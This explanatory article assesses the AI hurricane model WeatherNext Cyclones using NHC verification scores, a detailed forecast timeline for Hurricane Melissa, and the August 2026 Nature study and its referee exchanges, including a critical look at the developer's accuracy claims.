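The AI model does not appear in the NHC's official tables, where "ECMWF" means the physics-based model. The NHC includes a model only if it was available for at least two-thirds of the official forecasts at every lead time.

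### Rapid intensification

Average errors show little about how well a model predicts the cases forecasters fear most. For rapid intensification, the NHC also uses the critical success index, which is the number of correct predictions divided by the number of times rapid intensification was forecast or observed.

Suppose a season has ten episodes of rapid intensification. A model predicts six, and four of those predictions are right. It has four hits, six misses and two false alarms, so its index is 4 ÷ 12, or 0.33. Correctly predicting that a storm won't intensify rapidly doesn't raise the index, because that prediction is nearly always right.

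*2025 NHC Verification Report Preview* (Cangialosi, Martinez and Papin, 2025) compared forecasts for the Atlantic storms that rapidly intensified in 2025. The official forecasts, which human forecasters make, detected more of the episodes and had a higher index than any model available in real time. WeatherNext Cyclones scored about the same as HWRF, the older regional model.

The final report reaches the same conclusion about official forecasts, but it combines data from 2023 to 2025, and WeatherNext Cyclones was live only in 2025. The preview is therefore better evidence about this model, although its figures were preliminary and covered only one ocean.

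One likely reason GDMI did worse here, despite matching the official forecast on average intensity, is that it is an average of the ensemble's members. If 20 of the 50 members predict a rise of 50 knots in a day and the other 30 predict a rise of 10, the average rise is 26 knots. That is just under the threshold for rapid intensification, so GDMI doesn't forecast it, even though the ensemble gives it a 40% chance.

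The full ensemble did better when DeMaria scored its probabilities using the Brier skill score, which measures how much a forecast improves on a baseline's Brier score. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. For example, a 70% forecast of rapid intensification has a Brier score of 0.09 if the storm does intensify rapidly and 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower Brier scores are better and give higher skill scores. Local 10 reported that, across the Atlantic and eastern Pacific, the ensemble was the best system tested for rapid intensification two to three days ahead but struggled at shorter range.

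The weakness at short range may arise because the network never receives a storm's observed wind speed. Forecasters have that measurement, along with aircraft data and satellite images that can show an eye forming. Lowry added that the old tracker may have affected the scores.

This also changes how a forecaster should read the model. When GDMI shows a storm strengthening by 25 knots in a day, the ensemble members may all forecast about 25 knots, or some may forecast little change and others extreme strengthening.

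### The best individual model and the official forecast

In an interview that the Texas television station KVIA carried, Hogsett said WeatherNext Cyclones appeared to be "one of the top-performing individual models". The official results support that description, and for track the model was the best individual model in both oceans at nearly every lead time. "Individual" excludes the consensus aids and the official forecast, which draw on many models. WeatherNext Cyclones could therefore lead the individual models while the official forecast still beat most of the guidance.

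Hogsett went further in the National Weather Service interview, saying that the official forecast is the most skilful and consistent and surpasses any individual model. The centre's tables show otherwise for track in 2025. The claim is better supported for intensity in the eastern Pacific and for rapid intensification in the Atlantic. It also holds, with a few narrow exceptions, for track in the three-year comparisons from 2023 to 2025, which don't include WeatherNext Cyclones.

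The comparison does not fully separate the forecasters' skill from the model's, because forecasters could see the model's output and some of the official forecast's accuracy may have come from it. Following the model alone would have given better Atlantic tracks at three days, but forecasters could not have known that in August, when the model had done well on past storms but had almost no record on live ones. ECMWF's physics-based model was the best individual model for Atlantic tracks over 2023–2025 as a whole, but in 2025 it was only average up to three days ahead.

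Consensus aids are the usual way to use a strong model without depending on it, since they can give the model more weight as its record grows. In the March 2026 report, the NHC said that before the next season it would review which models its consensus aids should include.

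## Hurricane Melissa, October 2025

Most of the public claims for WeatherNext Cyclones come from one storm, Hurricane Melissa, which hit southwestern Jamaica on 28 October 2025 with winds of 160 knots (185 mph). It was the strongest hurricane on record to hit Jamaica, and only two other Atlantic hurricanes have had winds as strong at landfall. The Watchers' *Post-season NHC report finds Melissa tied for strongest Atlantic hurricane* (2026) summarises the NHC's final report on the storm.

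With each forecast, the NHC publishes a discussion explaining what the models showed and which ones the forecast follows. Forecasters wrote these discussions before anyone knew the outcome, which makes the discussions a good check on later claims. Times below are US Eastern, one hour ahead of Jamaica.

### 21 and 22 October: Haiti or the open Caribbean

The earliest hint of Melissa came from a physics-based system. On 13 October, a tropical wave, a moving trough of low pressure with thunderstorms, left the African coast. That day, ECMWF's long-range forecast gave the western Caribbean a 10–20% chance of a tropical storm in the week of 27 October, compared with the usual 2–5%, according to Magnusson and Prates's ECMWF newsletter article *Hurricane Melissa*.

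The National Hurricane Center (NHC) named Melissa at 11 am on 21 October, when its winds were about 45 knots. In *Tropical Storm Melissa Discussion Number 1* (2025), the NHC expected strengthening to be "slow and steady, not rapid", with winds of 70 knots after five days. Two physics-based models, the GFS and HWRF, forecast a turn to the northeast, while others forecast that the storm would stall or drift west. Most members of the GFS, ECMWF and WeatherNext Cyclones ensembles kept it in the Caribbean. The official forecast track ran between GDMI, the average of WeatherNext Cyclones' ensemble, and the consensus aid HCCA.

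The models forecast different tracks because they forecast different structures for the storm. Wind shear was tilting Melissa, so the circulation a few kilometres up was well east of the one at the surface. The National Hurricane Center's *Tropical Storm Melissa Discussion Number 2* (2025) described two possibilities. If the storm became upright, as in the GFS, winds through a deep layer of the atmosphere could carry it northeast over Hispaniola, the island shared by Haiti and the Dominican Republic. If it stayed tilted, it would probably stall and then drift west as high pressure built to its north.

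The second possibility was worse for Jamaica. A storm that organised early would soon reach land, while one that stayed weak for a few days would remain over very warm water and could strengthen once the shear eased.

Google DeepMind contrasts WeatherNext Cyclones with traditional models that "wavered" between a weak storm hitting Haiti and a strengthening one heading for Jamaica, but its own model wavered too. On the morning of 22 October, WeatherNext Cyclones (GDMI) joined the GFS in forecasting a turn to the northeast, and a significant fraction of the ensemble's members hit Hispaniola, according to the National Hurricane Center's *Tropical Storm Melissa Discussion Number 5* (2025). Philippe Papin, the forecaster on duty, leaned towards ECMWF's slower, more westerly track and moved the official one only slightly east of it, "out of respect of the reliable GDMI aid". Following GDMI alone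 would have moved the forecast towards Hispaniola, which Melissa never hit.

Six days before landfall, the model's average track was still changing a lot from one day to the next. This is hard to reconcile with Michigan Public (2025), which reported that models' forecasts differed a week before landfall and that Google's was the one that got the path and the Category 5 strength right.

The regional physics-based models were already forecasting a dangerous storm. By 5 pm on 22 October, Papin had raised the five-day intensity forecast to 115 knots, just inside Category 4. In the National Hurricane Center's *Tropical Storm Melissa Discussion Number 6* (2025), he based the increase on falling wind shear, the regional models and HCCA, and noted that HAFS and HMON were higher still. He cited WeatherNext Cyclones only when explaining the track forecast.

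### 23 and 24 October: a 40-knot storm with a Category 4 forecast

On the morning of 23 October, ECMWF's model forecast that Melissa would pass south of Jamaica, Google DeepMind's model (GDMI) forecast a track over the island, and HMON forecast one to the north, according to the National Hurricane Center's *Tropical Storm Melissa Discussion Number 9* (2025). The official forecast track was roughly midway between those of HCCA and GDMI.

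By 5 pm, GDMI had "abruptly shifted" from the northeast side of the guidance to the southwest side, close to ECMWF's track, while HAFS had moved the other way. All 50 members of Google's ensemble now forecast that Melissa would become a major hurricane (Category 3 or above). At the time, its winds were only 40 knots, weaker than when the National Hurricane Center (NHC) had named it two days earlier. In the NHC's *Tropical Storm Melissa Discussion Number 10* (2025), Papin forecast rapid intensification to 125 knots, a Category 4 hurricane, and put the storm near western Jamaica at 2 pm on 28 October. Some regional models forecast even stronger winds. Papin wrote that the forecast agreed best with GDMI, and that many of the ensemble's members forecast a stronger storm.

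Melissa made landfall about half an hour before the time that five-day forecast was for, with winds 35 knots stronger than predicted. The forecast was one category too low, but it showed a disorganised tropical storm becoming a devastating hurricane in the right place.

Models still disagreed about the storm's track that night. The GFS and HAFS forecast that it would pass east of Jamaica. ECMWF's model, the British and Canadian global models, HCCA and WeatherNext Cyclones forecast that it would pass south of the island and then turn north, near or beyond the island's western end. The National Hurricane Center's *Tropical Storm Melissa Discussion Number 11* (2025) stayed with the western group, whose forecasts turned out to be right.

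At 11 am on 24 October, Melissa still had 40-knot winds, and aircraft had found its centre well east-southeast of the previous night's position. Every member of Google's ensemble now predicted that the storm would reach at least Category 4. Papin wrote in the National Hurricane Center's *Tropical Storm Melissa Discussion Number 13* (2025) that the main uncertainty was when rapid strengthening would start. The four-day forecast was for 130-knot winds just south of western Jamaica.

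This forecast's often-quoted track error of 11 nautical miles comes from Reinhart's NHC presentation. The error is for the storm's position at 8 am on 28 October, four days into the forecast and more than five hours before landfall, so it is not the distance between the forecast and actual landfall points.

A miss that small at four days also involves some luck, so Reinhart's average for the whole storm is more informative. The official five-day track error was about half the 2020–2024 average, despite weak steering winds and a large spread among the models.

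### 25 to 28 October: Category 5

By 11 am on 25 October, Melissa was almost a hurricane. It reached Category 5, which starts at 137 knots, in roughly 40 of the 50 ensemble members. In the National Hurricane Center's *Tropical Storm Melissa Discussion Number 17* (2025), Papin wrote, "I am not ready to forecast that intensity yet", because the track was too uncertain. The official forecast peaked at 135 knots, the highest Category 4 wind speed the NHC can forecast, because it forecasts winds in steps of five knots.

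Six hours later the winds had risen to 80 knots, and satellites showed a ring of cloud around the centre that often comes before rapid intensification. Four-fifths of Google's ensemble members still peaked at Category 5, and now HAFS-A did too. Even the GFS, which for days had forecast a track too far east, now forecast landfall in Jamaica. The National Hurricane Center's *Hurricane Melissa Discussion Number 18* (2025) raised the official forecast to Category 5, with a peak of 140 knots.

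The track models disagreed on the morning of 25 October. WeatherNext Cyclones and ECMWF's AI model had the storm moving west or even west-southwest, while ECMWF's physics-based model and HAFS had it drifting west-northwest towards Jamaica. In that afternoon's discussion, Papin wrote that a dip slightly south of due west would not be surprising, but kept the official track slightly north of west.

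Melissa did dip south, and at 5 am on 27 October its centre was at 16.4°N, 77.8°W, a little below its latitude on the afternoon of 25 October. The official forecast position, interpolated to that hour, was about 35 nautical miles to the northeast. The AI models had the direction right, and the difference mattered because a storm further from Jamaica's mountains has longer to strengthen.

ECMWF's physics-based and AI ensembles did less well. Magnusson and Prates found that both predicted the storm would turn north earlier than it did. As a result, even forecasts from around 25 October placed the risk in eastern rather than western Jamaica.

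Early on 27 October, an Air Force crew measured winds of 154 knots at flight level. Forecasters usually multiply such a reading by about 0.9 to estimate the surface wind, which gives about 140 knots. The National Hurricane Center's *Hurricane Melissa Discussion Number 24* (2025) therefore declared Melissa a Category 5 hurricane, nine hours before the peak time in the 25 October forecast.

Melissa kept strengthening. According to The Watchers, its sustained winds peaked at 190 mph (165 knots), tying Hurricane Allen in 1980 for the highest on record in the Atlantic. An instrument dropped from an aircraft measured a gust of 252 mph in the eyewall, the strongest any such instrument has recorded in a tropical cyclone. The storm made landfall near New Hope at about 1:25 pm on 28 October.

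Allen and colleagues compared the official forecast, WeatherNext Cyclones and ECMWF's corrected AI model in a case study of Melissa near Jamaica. All three underestimated the storm's peak intensity, though the two AI systems roughly followed its intensification and mature phase.

### What the 80% counted

Google DeepMind says its model predicted a Category 5 landfall in Jamaica "with 80% confidence" five days ahead and with nearly 100% three days ahead. These percentages are the share of the ensemble's 50 members that forecast such a landfall, so 80% means 40 members.

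A percentage based on 50 members is also slightly noisy. If the model's underlying chance were exactly 80%, nearly four in five of its ensembles would contain between 37 and 43 such members. A difference between 76% and 84% would therefore mean very little.

The NHC's discussions describe the ensemble in five forecasts over these days, including the one in the National Hurricane Center's *Tropical Storm Melissa Discussion Number 14* (2025):

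| Forecast issued | Days before landfall | Melissa's winds (knots) | Highest official forecast (knots) | Members of Google's ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 October, 5 pm | 4.9 | 40 | 125 | All 50 reach Category 3 or above |
| 24 October, 11 am | 4.1 | 40 | 130 | All 50 reach Category 4 or above |
| 24 October, 5 pm | 3.9 | 55 | 135 | Most reach Category 5 |
| 25 October, 11 am | 3.1 | 60 | 135 | About 40 reach Category 5 |
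| 25 October, 5 pm | 2.9 | 80 | 140 | About 40 reach Category 5 |

The forecasters counted members in which Melissa reached Category 5 at any time. Google DeepMind describes a narrower event, in which Melissa hit Jamaica as a Category 5 hurricane. A member in which the storm reached Category 5 but weakened below it before landfall, or passed west of the island, would count towards the first total but not the second.

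This makes the three-day figure hard to accept as stated. A member must reach Category 5 to make landfall at that strength, so if only 40 members reached it, at most 80% can have had a Category 5 landfall. The three-day mark fell between the two discussions of 25 October, and both put the share reaching Category 5 at about four-fifths. The share may have been higher in a slightly later run, or "near 100%" may refer to a less demanding outcome, such as a major hurricane making landfall in Jamaica.

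The five-day figure is possible but doubtful. The 23 October discussion gives no count for Category 5, and Papin's comment on 25 October that 40 members was "similar to the previous cycles" could include runs from two days earlier. But on the night of 23 October the model's track turned north near or west of Jamaica's western end, so it might have missed the island. For 80% to be right, at least 40 members would still have had to cross Jamaica at Category 5. The figure more probably describes members in which the storm reached Category 5 anywhere, whether or not it hit Jamaica.

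In its account, Google DeepMind does not identify the runs or explain how it counted a landfall. Weather Lab's archive of past forecasts should allow someone to repeat the count.

Even if the 80% forecast was correct, a single storm can't show that the model's probabilities are reliable. Testing that takes many storms, because an event given an 80% chance should fail to happen about one time in five.

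The official five-day forecast was Category 4, so the model's ensemble included a more extreme and more accurate forecast than the NHC's single figure. But Papin stressed on 25 October that there is "very little practical difference" in overall impact between a Category 4 and a Category 5 landfall, and the key messages for Jamaica were already about catastrophic flooding and long power cuts.

### The first Category 5 forecast from Category 1

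Google DeepMind also says that the NHC had never before predicted that a Category 1 storm would reach Category 5. Melissa was indeed a Category 1 storm when the NHC first forecast 140 knots, on the afternoon of 25 October. Its winds were then 80 knots, near the top of that category.

It is less certain that this was a first, because that claim comes only from the company and does not appear in the discussion. Reinhart found that Melissa's forecasts gave a better picture of peak strength at landfall than those for other recent Category 5 storms, which is consistent with the claim but doesn't cover earlier storms.

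Melissa was weak and badly organised when forecasters first identified it, but it was already a tropical storm, not "a weak tropical depression" as Google DeepMind describes it. A depression has winds below 34 knots. The NHC's first advisory put Melissa's winds at 45 knots, and according to The Watchers' summary of the NHC's final report, Melissa formed as a tropical storm with winds of 46 mph (40 knots).

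Reinhart's presentation is also generous in crediting the NHC with nearly three days' notice of a Category 5 landfall. The NHC's forecast of 25 October showed a Category 5 hurricane just offshore. It had the storm peaking at 140 knots on the afternoon of 27 October and weakening to 130 knots, a Category 4, by early the next morning, while still approaching the coast. In the forecast's text, Papin expected the storm to be at least Category 4 over Jamaica.

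The warning still came much earlier than it had for Hurricane Otis two years before. Forecasters predicted Category 5 about 68 hours before Melissa hit Jamaica, compared with less than seven hours before Otis hit Acapulco.

### How much of the forecast came from the model

WeatherNext Cyclones' clearest contribution was to the track forecast. Reinhart found that GDMI was the best guidance for Melissa, about as accurate as the official forecast or slightly better, and considerably more accurate than every other individual model. Forecasters gave weight to the model from the first advisory. On 25 October, Papin cited its record that season as a reason to lean towards the AI models when the traditional ones disagreed.

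The forecasters were right not to always rely on GDMI. The official track was usually a blend of GDMI and HCCA, which limited the effect on the forecast when GDMI jumped from one side of the guidance to the other on 22 October.

Credit for the intensity forecasts is more evenly shared among the models. HAFS and HMON were forecasting a very strong hurricane on 22 October, and by 25 October HAFS had been producing a peak near Category 5 "on and off" for several days. But HAFS could forecast an extreme storm in one run and a weaker one in the next, which gave forecasters reason to hesitate. From 23 October, all 50 members of Google's ensemble forecast a major hurricane, though they differed on the details. This agreement supports Local 10's report that the model gave forecasters the confidence to be unusually aggressive.

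According to Reinhart, the official forecast up to four days ahead had lower intensity errors for Melissa than any of the guidance, including the average of Google's ensemble. Papin repeatedly put the forecast at the high end of the guidance, near GDMI. Forecasters could also see that many of the ensemble's members predicted an even stronger storm, so some of their advantage may have come from the ensemble itself.

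Aircraft and satellites helped most with timing. The models predicted that Melissa would intensify rapidly once it became upright, but they differed on when that would happen. On 24 October, aircraft and satellite observations showed that the centre had probably re-formed under a burst of thunderstorms. That night, aircraft radar showed that the circulation about 5.5 km up was still displaced by 20 to 25 nautical miles, according to the National Hurricane Center's *Tropical Storm Melissa Discussion Number 15* (2025). By the next morning, radar showed a much better aligned storm with a partial eyewall, and that afternoon the official forecast rose to Category 5.

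These observations also reached WeatherNext Cyclones indirectly, through the ECMWF analysis from which it starts. Magnusson and Prates report that after Melissa intensified, the central pressure in ECMWF's analyses was wrong by around 60 millibars, even though aircraft had measured the storm thoroughly. They ask whether the storm's core was too small for the system that merges observations into the analysis. Forecasters relied on the NHC's usual adjustment to bring the model's forecasts up to the storm's real strength. The five-day forecast did not have this problem because Melissa was still weak when the model made it.

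WeatherNext Cyclones' success in forecasting Melissa's intensity did not extend to all AI models. Magnusson and Prates found that ECMWF's AI ensemble did not capture the intensification at all, while some members of its physics-based ensemble did, though none reached a pressure as low as Melissa's. Hogsett's statement in the National Weather Service interview that "the AI models" had identified Melissa's likely track and intensity very early is therefore too broad on intensity.

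Hogsett also warned against judging a tool by one storm and said that traditional models had done better in other cases. The rapid intensification test by Allen and colleagues supports this warning. WeatherNext Cyclones had an average error of 23.8 knots in that test, compared with 20.1 for the official forecast.

These records don't show what the NHC would have forecast without the model. It would very probably still have predicted a major hurricane near Jamaica, since Papin had done so on 22 October with little help from the model on intensity. The model's influence is easier to see over the next three days, when the official intensity forecast rose from 115 to 140 knots and the official track stayed in the west, while HAFS and the GFS produced tracks farther east.

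### Jamaica's warning and the toll

Jamaica was under a tropical storm watch from the first advisory. On the afternoon of 22 October, almost six days before landfall, the National Hurricane Center (NHC) urged people there to finish their preparations quickly. A hurricane watch followed at 8 am the next day (NHC, *Hurricane Watch Now in Effect for Jamaica*, 2025). By 25 October the island was under a hurricane warning, and the NHC told people to finish all preparations that day. On 27 October it told them not to leave their shelters.

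The hurricane watch was issued nine hours before the official forecast rose to 125 knots, and before GDMI consistently forecast a western track, so Jamaica's earliest warnings can't have depended on the 80% forecast. The more confident forecasts of the following days affected how severe a disaster people were told to expect.

The storm's slowness also gave Jamaican officials more time to prepare than the first warnings had implied, though people had to stay ready for almost a week. On 22 October, the NHC thought strong winds could arrive by late on the 23rd, but Melissa moved at one to three knots for days, often no faster than walking pace.

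Google DeepMind says the NHC gave Jamaica's Meteorological Service "unprecedented lead time", which let officials mobilise resources and coordinate evacuations. The company does not say how many people moved or when. Its evidence is a statement by Evan Thompson, the service's principal director, who said of early evacuation and better preparation, "It does actually save their lives." Thompson is well placed to judge whether a warning was useful, but he was speaking about preparation in general and did not separate the model's contribution from the rest of the forecast.

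Despite the warning, Melissa caused 45 deaths in Jamaica and US$8.8 billion in losses, about 41% of the country's yearly economic output, according to The Watchers. The sea rose by 7 to 11 feet along the coast, and 32 inches of rain fell at Knock Patrick. Wind, floods and landslides damaged or destroyed tens of thousands of homes and other structures. After the storm, there was an outbreak of leptospirosis, a bacterial disease that spreads in floodwater.

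Neither Google DeepMind nor Reinhart estimates how many lives the earlier forecast saved. Doing so would require knowing what the NHC would have forecast without the model, which decisions in Jamaica would have changed, and how many of the people who moved would otherwise have died. The death toll alone isn't enough to make that estimate. Otis killed a similar number of people, at least 52, with far less warning, but this doesn't show that Melissa's warning made no difference, because Otis hit a different population on a different coast.

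Forty-three people died in Haiti, almost as many as in Jamaica, although the centre of the storm never crossed Haiti. Camp Perrin, in the southwest, had nearly 37 inches of rain, and rivers overflowed. The NHC had been warning of catastrophic flash flooding in southwestern Haiti since 23 October. Four people died in the Dominican Republic and one in Cuba, where Melissa came ashore as a Category 3 hurricane the day after it hit Jamaica. Two more died in Florida when an aircraft supporting the relief effort crashed, bringing the total death toll to 95.

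## The Nature study of August 2026: tests, results and reviewers' objections

*Nature* published the study of WeatherNext Cyclones on 6 August 2026, just over nine months after Hurricane Melissa. Alet and colleagues tested the model on hundreds of tropical cyclones from 2023 and 2024, so their results are a much better measure of its average accuracy than its forecasts for a single storm.

Nine of the study's 32 authors come from the NHC, Colorado State University or the UK Met Office. They include John Cangialosi and Jonathan Martinez, who compile the NHC's yearly verification report, and James Franklin and Mark DeMaria, who scored the model during the 2025 season. The tests follow the NHC's rules, which makes them stricter than most developers' tests. But much of the evidence for the model, including the NHC's official scores for 2025, comes from people who helped write the study.

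### How the tests worked

For each test year, the team retrained the model on data from earlier years and changed nothing else. The version that ran live in 2025 was trained on data up to the end of 2024, according to Hugging Face.

The 2025 test is narrower than the others. It covers only the Atlantic and the eastern Pacific, and scores the ensemble's average but not its probabilities. The developers explain in the *Peer Review File* that the best-track records for other oceans were still provisional and not yet reliable on which systems counted as tropical storms.

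The three main comparison models were ENS, the leading global ensemble; HAFS, the leading regional model for intensity and size; and GenCast, the strongest earlier AI model. HAFS uses a 6 km grid for the region and a 2 km grid that moves with the storm. NOAA runs it only for the Atlantic and the eastern Pacific, so the comparisons with HAFS include no western Pacific typhoons.

Alet and colleagues made some choices that favoured rival models. They scored ENS as if forecasters could use a run six hours old instead of the usual 12, matching the age of their own model's runs. They also used central pressure to correct GenCast's weak winds. A referee suggested a newer pressure formula from 2017, but the team replied that they had no time to apply it and did not expect it to lift GenCast above HAFS.

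ENS was up to date for most of the cyclones. About three-quarters of those worldwide, and nearly all of those in the Atlantic and eastern Pacific, came after its June 2023 upgrade.

Most of the headline scores come from matched comparisons. A forecast counts only if the storm was still tropical or subtropical at the time being forecast and every model in the comparison had predicted that it would still exist. A hurricane that turns into an ordinary mid-latitude storm is therefore excluded from that point on, even if it is still dangerous.

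Matching keeps a model from gaining an unfair advantage when it wrongly predicts that a storm will die out. Suppose two models each make ten three-day forecasts. Both miss by 100 km on the eight easy ones. On the two hard ones, model A misses by 300 km, while model B wrongly predicts that the storm will die out and so has no position to score. Model A's average error is 140 km and model B's is 100 km, although B did worse. A matched comparison drops the two hard forecasts for both models, so they tie at 100 km.

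These are the numbers of matched forecasts for the Atlantic and eastern Pacific in 2023 and 2024:

| Compared with | 1 day | 2 days | 3 days | 4 days | 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regional models (two versions of HAFS, HWRF and HMON) | 718 | 530 | 390 | 292 | 216 |
| Global models (ENS, ECMWF's single forecast and NOAA's ensemble, GEFS) | 720 | 534 | 390 | 148 | 103 |

The set of forecasts compared depends on which models are included. At four and five days, the comparison with global models has about half as many forecasts as the other comparison, probably because ECMWF ran its single forecast that far ahead only twice a day.

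Many of the 216 forecasts describe the same storm six hours apart, so they amount to fewer than 216 independent tests. To allow for this, the team tested significance by resampling whole storms. They drew storms at random, with repeats, to make 1,000 alternative sets and compared the models on each. A lead that depended on two or three storms would disappear in many of those sets.

### The extra day on track

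WeatherNext Cyclones had a smaller average track error than all seven of these models at every lead time from one to five days. A Google DeepMind chart shows its three-day error was around 100 km in 2023, 2024 and 2025.

Alet and colleagues expressed the gain as time by comparing the lead times at which each model's average error reached 300 km. Their model reached that error 27 hours later than ENS. At the lead time when ENS's error was 300 km, their model's was 100 km smaller.

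The NHC's official results for 2025 allow a rough check on live forecasts. In the Atlantic, the model's three-day error was 66.5 nautical miles. ECMWF's physics-based model had errors of 37.8 at one day and 102.7 at three, so it would have reached 66.5 after roughly two days, which supports the claim of an extra day. The same calculation gives about 34 hours in the eastern Pacific.

But the extra day didn't hold at every range. At five days in the Atlantic, the two models were practically level.

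HAFS predicted storm tracks less accurately than the global ensembles, and a referee asked why, since it also follows the large-scale winds. The developers had discussed this with NHC forecasters and gave three reasons. HAFS can lose some large-scale information where its grids meet, some of its physics is tuned for intensity, and it makes a single forecast, so it can't reduce its error by averaging.

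Another referee noticed from maps of the errors that the model's advantage over HAFS and ENS seemed largest where storms changed direction. This would be valuable, because a turn often determines whether a storm hits land. The developers did not test the idea, and the model did mistime Hurricane Erin's turn in 2025.

The same referee's questions led to the finding that the model's track errors and intensity errors were almost unrelated, with correlations between −0.12 and 0.10 at lead times from one to seven days. This could help forecasters, because it means that an accurate track forecast is no reason to trust the model's wind speed forecast more.

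### Intensity and the benefit of averaging

The model beat the same seven rivals on intensity at almost all lead times. Google DeepMind's chart shows a three-day error of around 11 knots in each year from 2023 to 2025. The NHC's official figures for 2025 are higher, at 14.6 knots in the Atlantic and 12.9 in the eastern Pacific. The two sources cover different selections of forecasts. The NHC scored the forecasts its staff received at the time, most of which came from the older tracker.

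The results against HAFS are more mixed. Alet and colleagues mapped the differences and found more cases in which HAFS had the lower intensity error, with no clear link to the ocean or the distance from land. But their model's track forecasts were more accurate than those of HAFS almost everywhere.

The developers also told a referee that their model "consistently outperforms HAFS" whether a storm is weak or a major hurricane. They cited a near-zero correlation between the storm's strength and the gap between the two models. This means that the gap does not steadily grow or shrink as storms get stronger, but WeatherNext Cyclones could still do worse than HAFS in some classes of storm, and the maps contain many individual cases where it did worse.

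A more basic objection was that the study unfairly compared the average of 50 forecasts with a single HAFS forecast. Averaging reduces the error even when it adds no information. Suppose a storm's winds are equally likely to reach 80, 100 or 120 knots. A model that picks one of these values at random is off by about 18 knots on average, while a model that always forecasts the average, 100 knots, is off by about 13. If the possible winds follow a bell curve, the average of a large, well-calibrated ensemble has a 29% smaller error than a single member.

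Alet and colleagues acknowledge this systematic advantage. They defend the comparison by noting that forecasters routinely use ensemble averages and that the NHC scores them alongside single forecasts. They also point to their CRPS tests of whole ensembles, but those tests compare the model with ENS and GenCast, not with HAFS. In the *Peer Review File*, the developers say that the supplement also shows results for individual members, but no figure in the published supplement shows them.

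The average of ECMWF's ensemble, ENS, had a lower track error than the centre's single forecast only from three and a half days onwards, so averaging probably explains little of WeatherNext Cyclones' lead in track accuracy in the first three days.

Averaging did not improve ENS's intensity forecasts, which were about as accurate as the single forecast. That comparison is less helpful, because both systems make storms too weak and averaging can't remove an error that all the members share. HAFS underestimates intensity much less. In the 2025 Atlantic season, WeatherNext Cyclones' three-day intensity error was only 10% smaller than HAFS's, and averaging alone could account for a gap of that size.

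The study does not establish that a single forecast from WeatherNext Cyclones predicts a storm's strength better than a single forecast from HAFS. The source of the advantage hardly matters to a forecaster who needs the best available estimate, because a model that can produce 50 forecasts with little computing is more useful than one that needs too much computing to produce more than one.

The referees also challenged the description of the model as the "most skillful", asking which variables, oceans and lead times it applied to. The developers kept the phrase, arguing that their model was better for all of them. The description is fair for track in 2023 and 2024 but too broad for intensity, given the exceptions in their own results and HAFS's lead at five days in the eastern Pacific in 2025.

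The team added WeatherNext Cyclones to IVCN, a consensus aid that averages several intensity models, and the new version was more accurate than the old one at lead times up to five days. This may be the most practical of the intensity results, because NHC forecasters already rely on such consensus aids.

### Wind radii

The model was also more accurate than ENS, HAFS and the other physics-based models at predicting how far winds of 34, 50 and 64 knots would reach, at all lead times from one to five days in the main comparisons. This test excludes GenCast because it does not predict wind radii.

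The average error in wind radius depends on whether it includes storms that have no winds of a given strength. Suppose a model correctly predicts a radius of zero for three storms with no 64-knot winds, but misses the radius of a fourth storm by 20 km. Its average error is 5 km if all four storms count and 20 km if only the fourth does.

The developers showed the referees results from both scoring methods. The stricter method, which the NHC uses, scores a radius only when the storm and every model's forecast reach the given wind speed. At three days, this left 386 forecasts for 34-knot winds and 127 for 64-knot winds. Counting the radius as zero when winds fell short of that speed raised both samples to 406. The developers reported that their model stayed ahead under both methods, except at one lead time.

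The researchers told the referees that they had chosen the stricter method before seeing its results. But the charts in the published supplement have the same sample sizes for all three wind speeds, which suggests that they include the zeros. The model leads either way, but excluding the zeros would make the average errors look larger for the strong storms that matter most. The stricter method also has a flaw, because a model that fails to predict hurricane-force winds isn't scored on their extent.

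### Rapid intensification

Alet and colleagues calculated the probability of rapid intensification as the share of ensemble members in which it occurs, instead of using the ensemble's average. If 12 of 50 members show rapid intensification, the probability is 24%. A yes-or-no forecast also requires a threshold. In this example, a forecaster would predict rapid intensification with a threshold of 20% but not with one of 40%.

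A lower threshold catches more episodes but raises more false alarms. The team plotted this trade-off for a range of thresholds and compared it with the single points that HAFS and other operational models produce. When WeatherNext Cyclones caught the same share of episodes as these models, a larger share of its predictions often came true.

One referee found the chart crowded and asked for fewer thresholds. The developers kept them all to avoid being accused of choosing the flattering ones. Even so, comparing a curve with a single point favors the curve, because a reader can pick the best threshold afterwards, while a forecaster has to choose one before the storm.

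The test also covers only the first 24 hours of each forecast, in line with NHC practice. According to DeMaria's scores, the live ensemble did poorly at that range in 2025, although it was the best system tested at two to three days. The good result for 2023 and 2024 is therefore not enough to show that forecasters can rely on the model to predict rapid intensification in the next day.

One referee, who had already evaluated the live forecasts in separate research, wrote that live forecasting is much harder than standard tests of AI models, and that this model still gave better probabilities for intensity and rapid intensification than existing models. The review contains no figures, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

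### A decade of progress

Google DeepMind says the improvement "corresponds roughly to a decade's worth of meteorological progress". The claim rests on two comparisons. For each, Alet and colleagues measured how much an established model had improved between two periods about ten years apart, then measured how far their own model was ahead of it in 2023 and 2024:

| | Track | Intensity |
|---|---|---|
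| Established model | ENS | HWRF |
| Periods compared | 2005–2014 and 2015–2024 | 2009–2014 and 2019–2024 |
| Average error at which they measured the gain | 300 km | 15 knots |
| Established model's gain in a decade | 22 hours | 31 hours |
| WeatherNext Cyclones' gain over it | 27 hours | 40 hours |

At those rates of progress, the new model's lead is worth about 12 years on track and 13 on intensity.

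The track figure is the sounder of the two because it compares one ensemble's average with another's. It would be even higher if it measured the drop in error rather than the gain in time. ENS's error fell by 65 km over the decade, and WeatherNext Cyclones' error was another 100 km lower.

The intensity figure has a weakness, because HWRF makes single forecasts. Averaging may account for much of the new model's 40-hour gain, but it played no part in HWRF's 31-hour gain. When HWRF's average error is 15 knots, WeatherNext Cyclones' is 4 knots smaller, a reduction of 27%. That is close to the 29% by which averaging alone would reduce an ideal ensemble's error compared with that of one of its own members.

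HWRF is also an old model that HAFS has replaced. The team chose it because no other regional hurricane model has run continuously for so long, which makes it a sensible baseline for measuring the historical rate of progress. However, the best model available just before the latest advance would be a fairer baseline for measuring the size of that advance.

Google DeepMind reports an average advantage of more than 24 hours over other leading models in forecasting track, intensity and wind structure. For intensity, the strongest competing model was HAFS. The NHC's 2025 Atlantic results show a similar advantage. If errors grew steadily between the published lead times, HAFS's average intensity error passed 15 knots at a lead time of about 45 hours, and WeatherNext Cyclones' at about 75 hours. This gain of roughly 29 hours equals about nine years of progress at HWRF's rate of improvement.

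WeatherNext Cyclones had a smaller advantage over HAFS in the eastern Pacific. Its three-day forecasts were about as accurate as HAFS forecasts made half a day closer to the event, but at five days HAFS's error was 4.7 knots lower.

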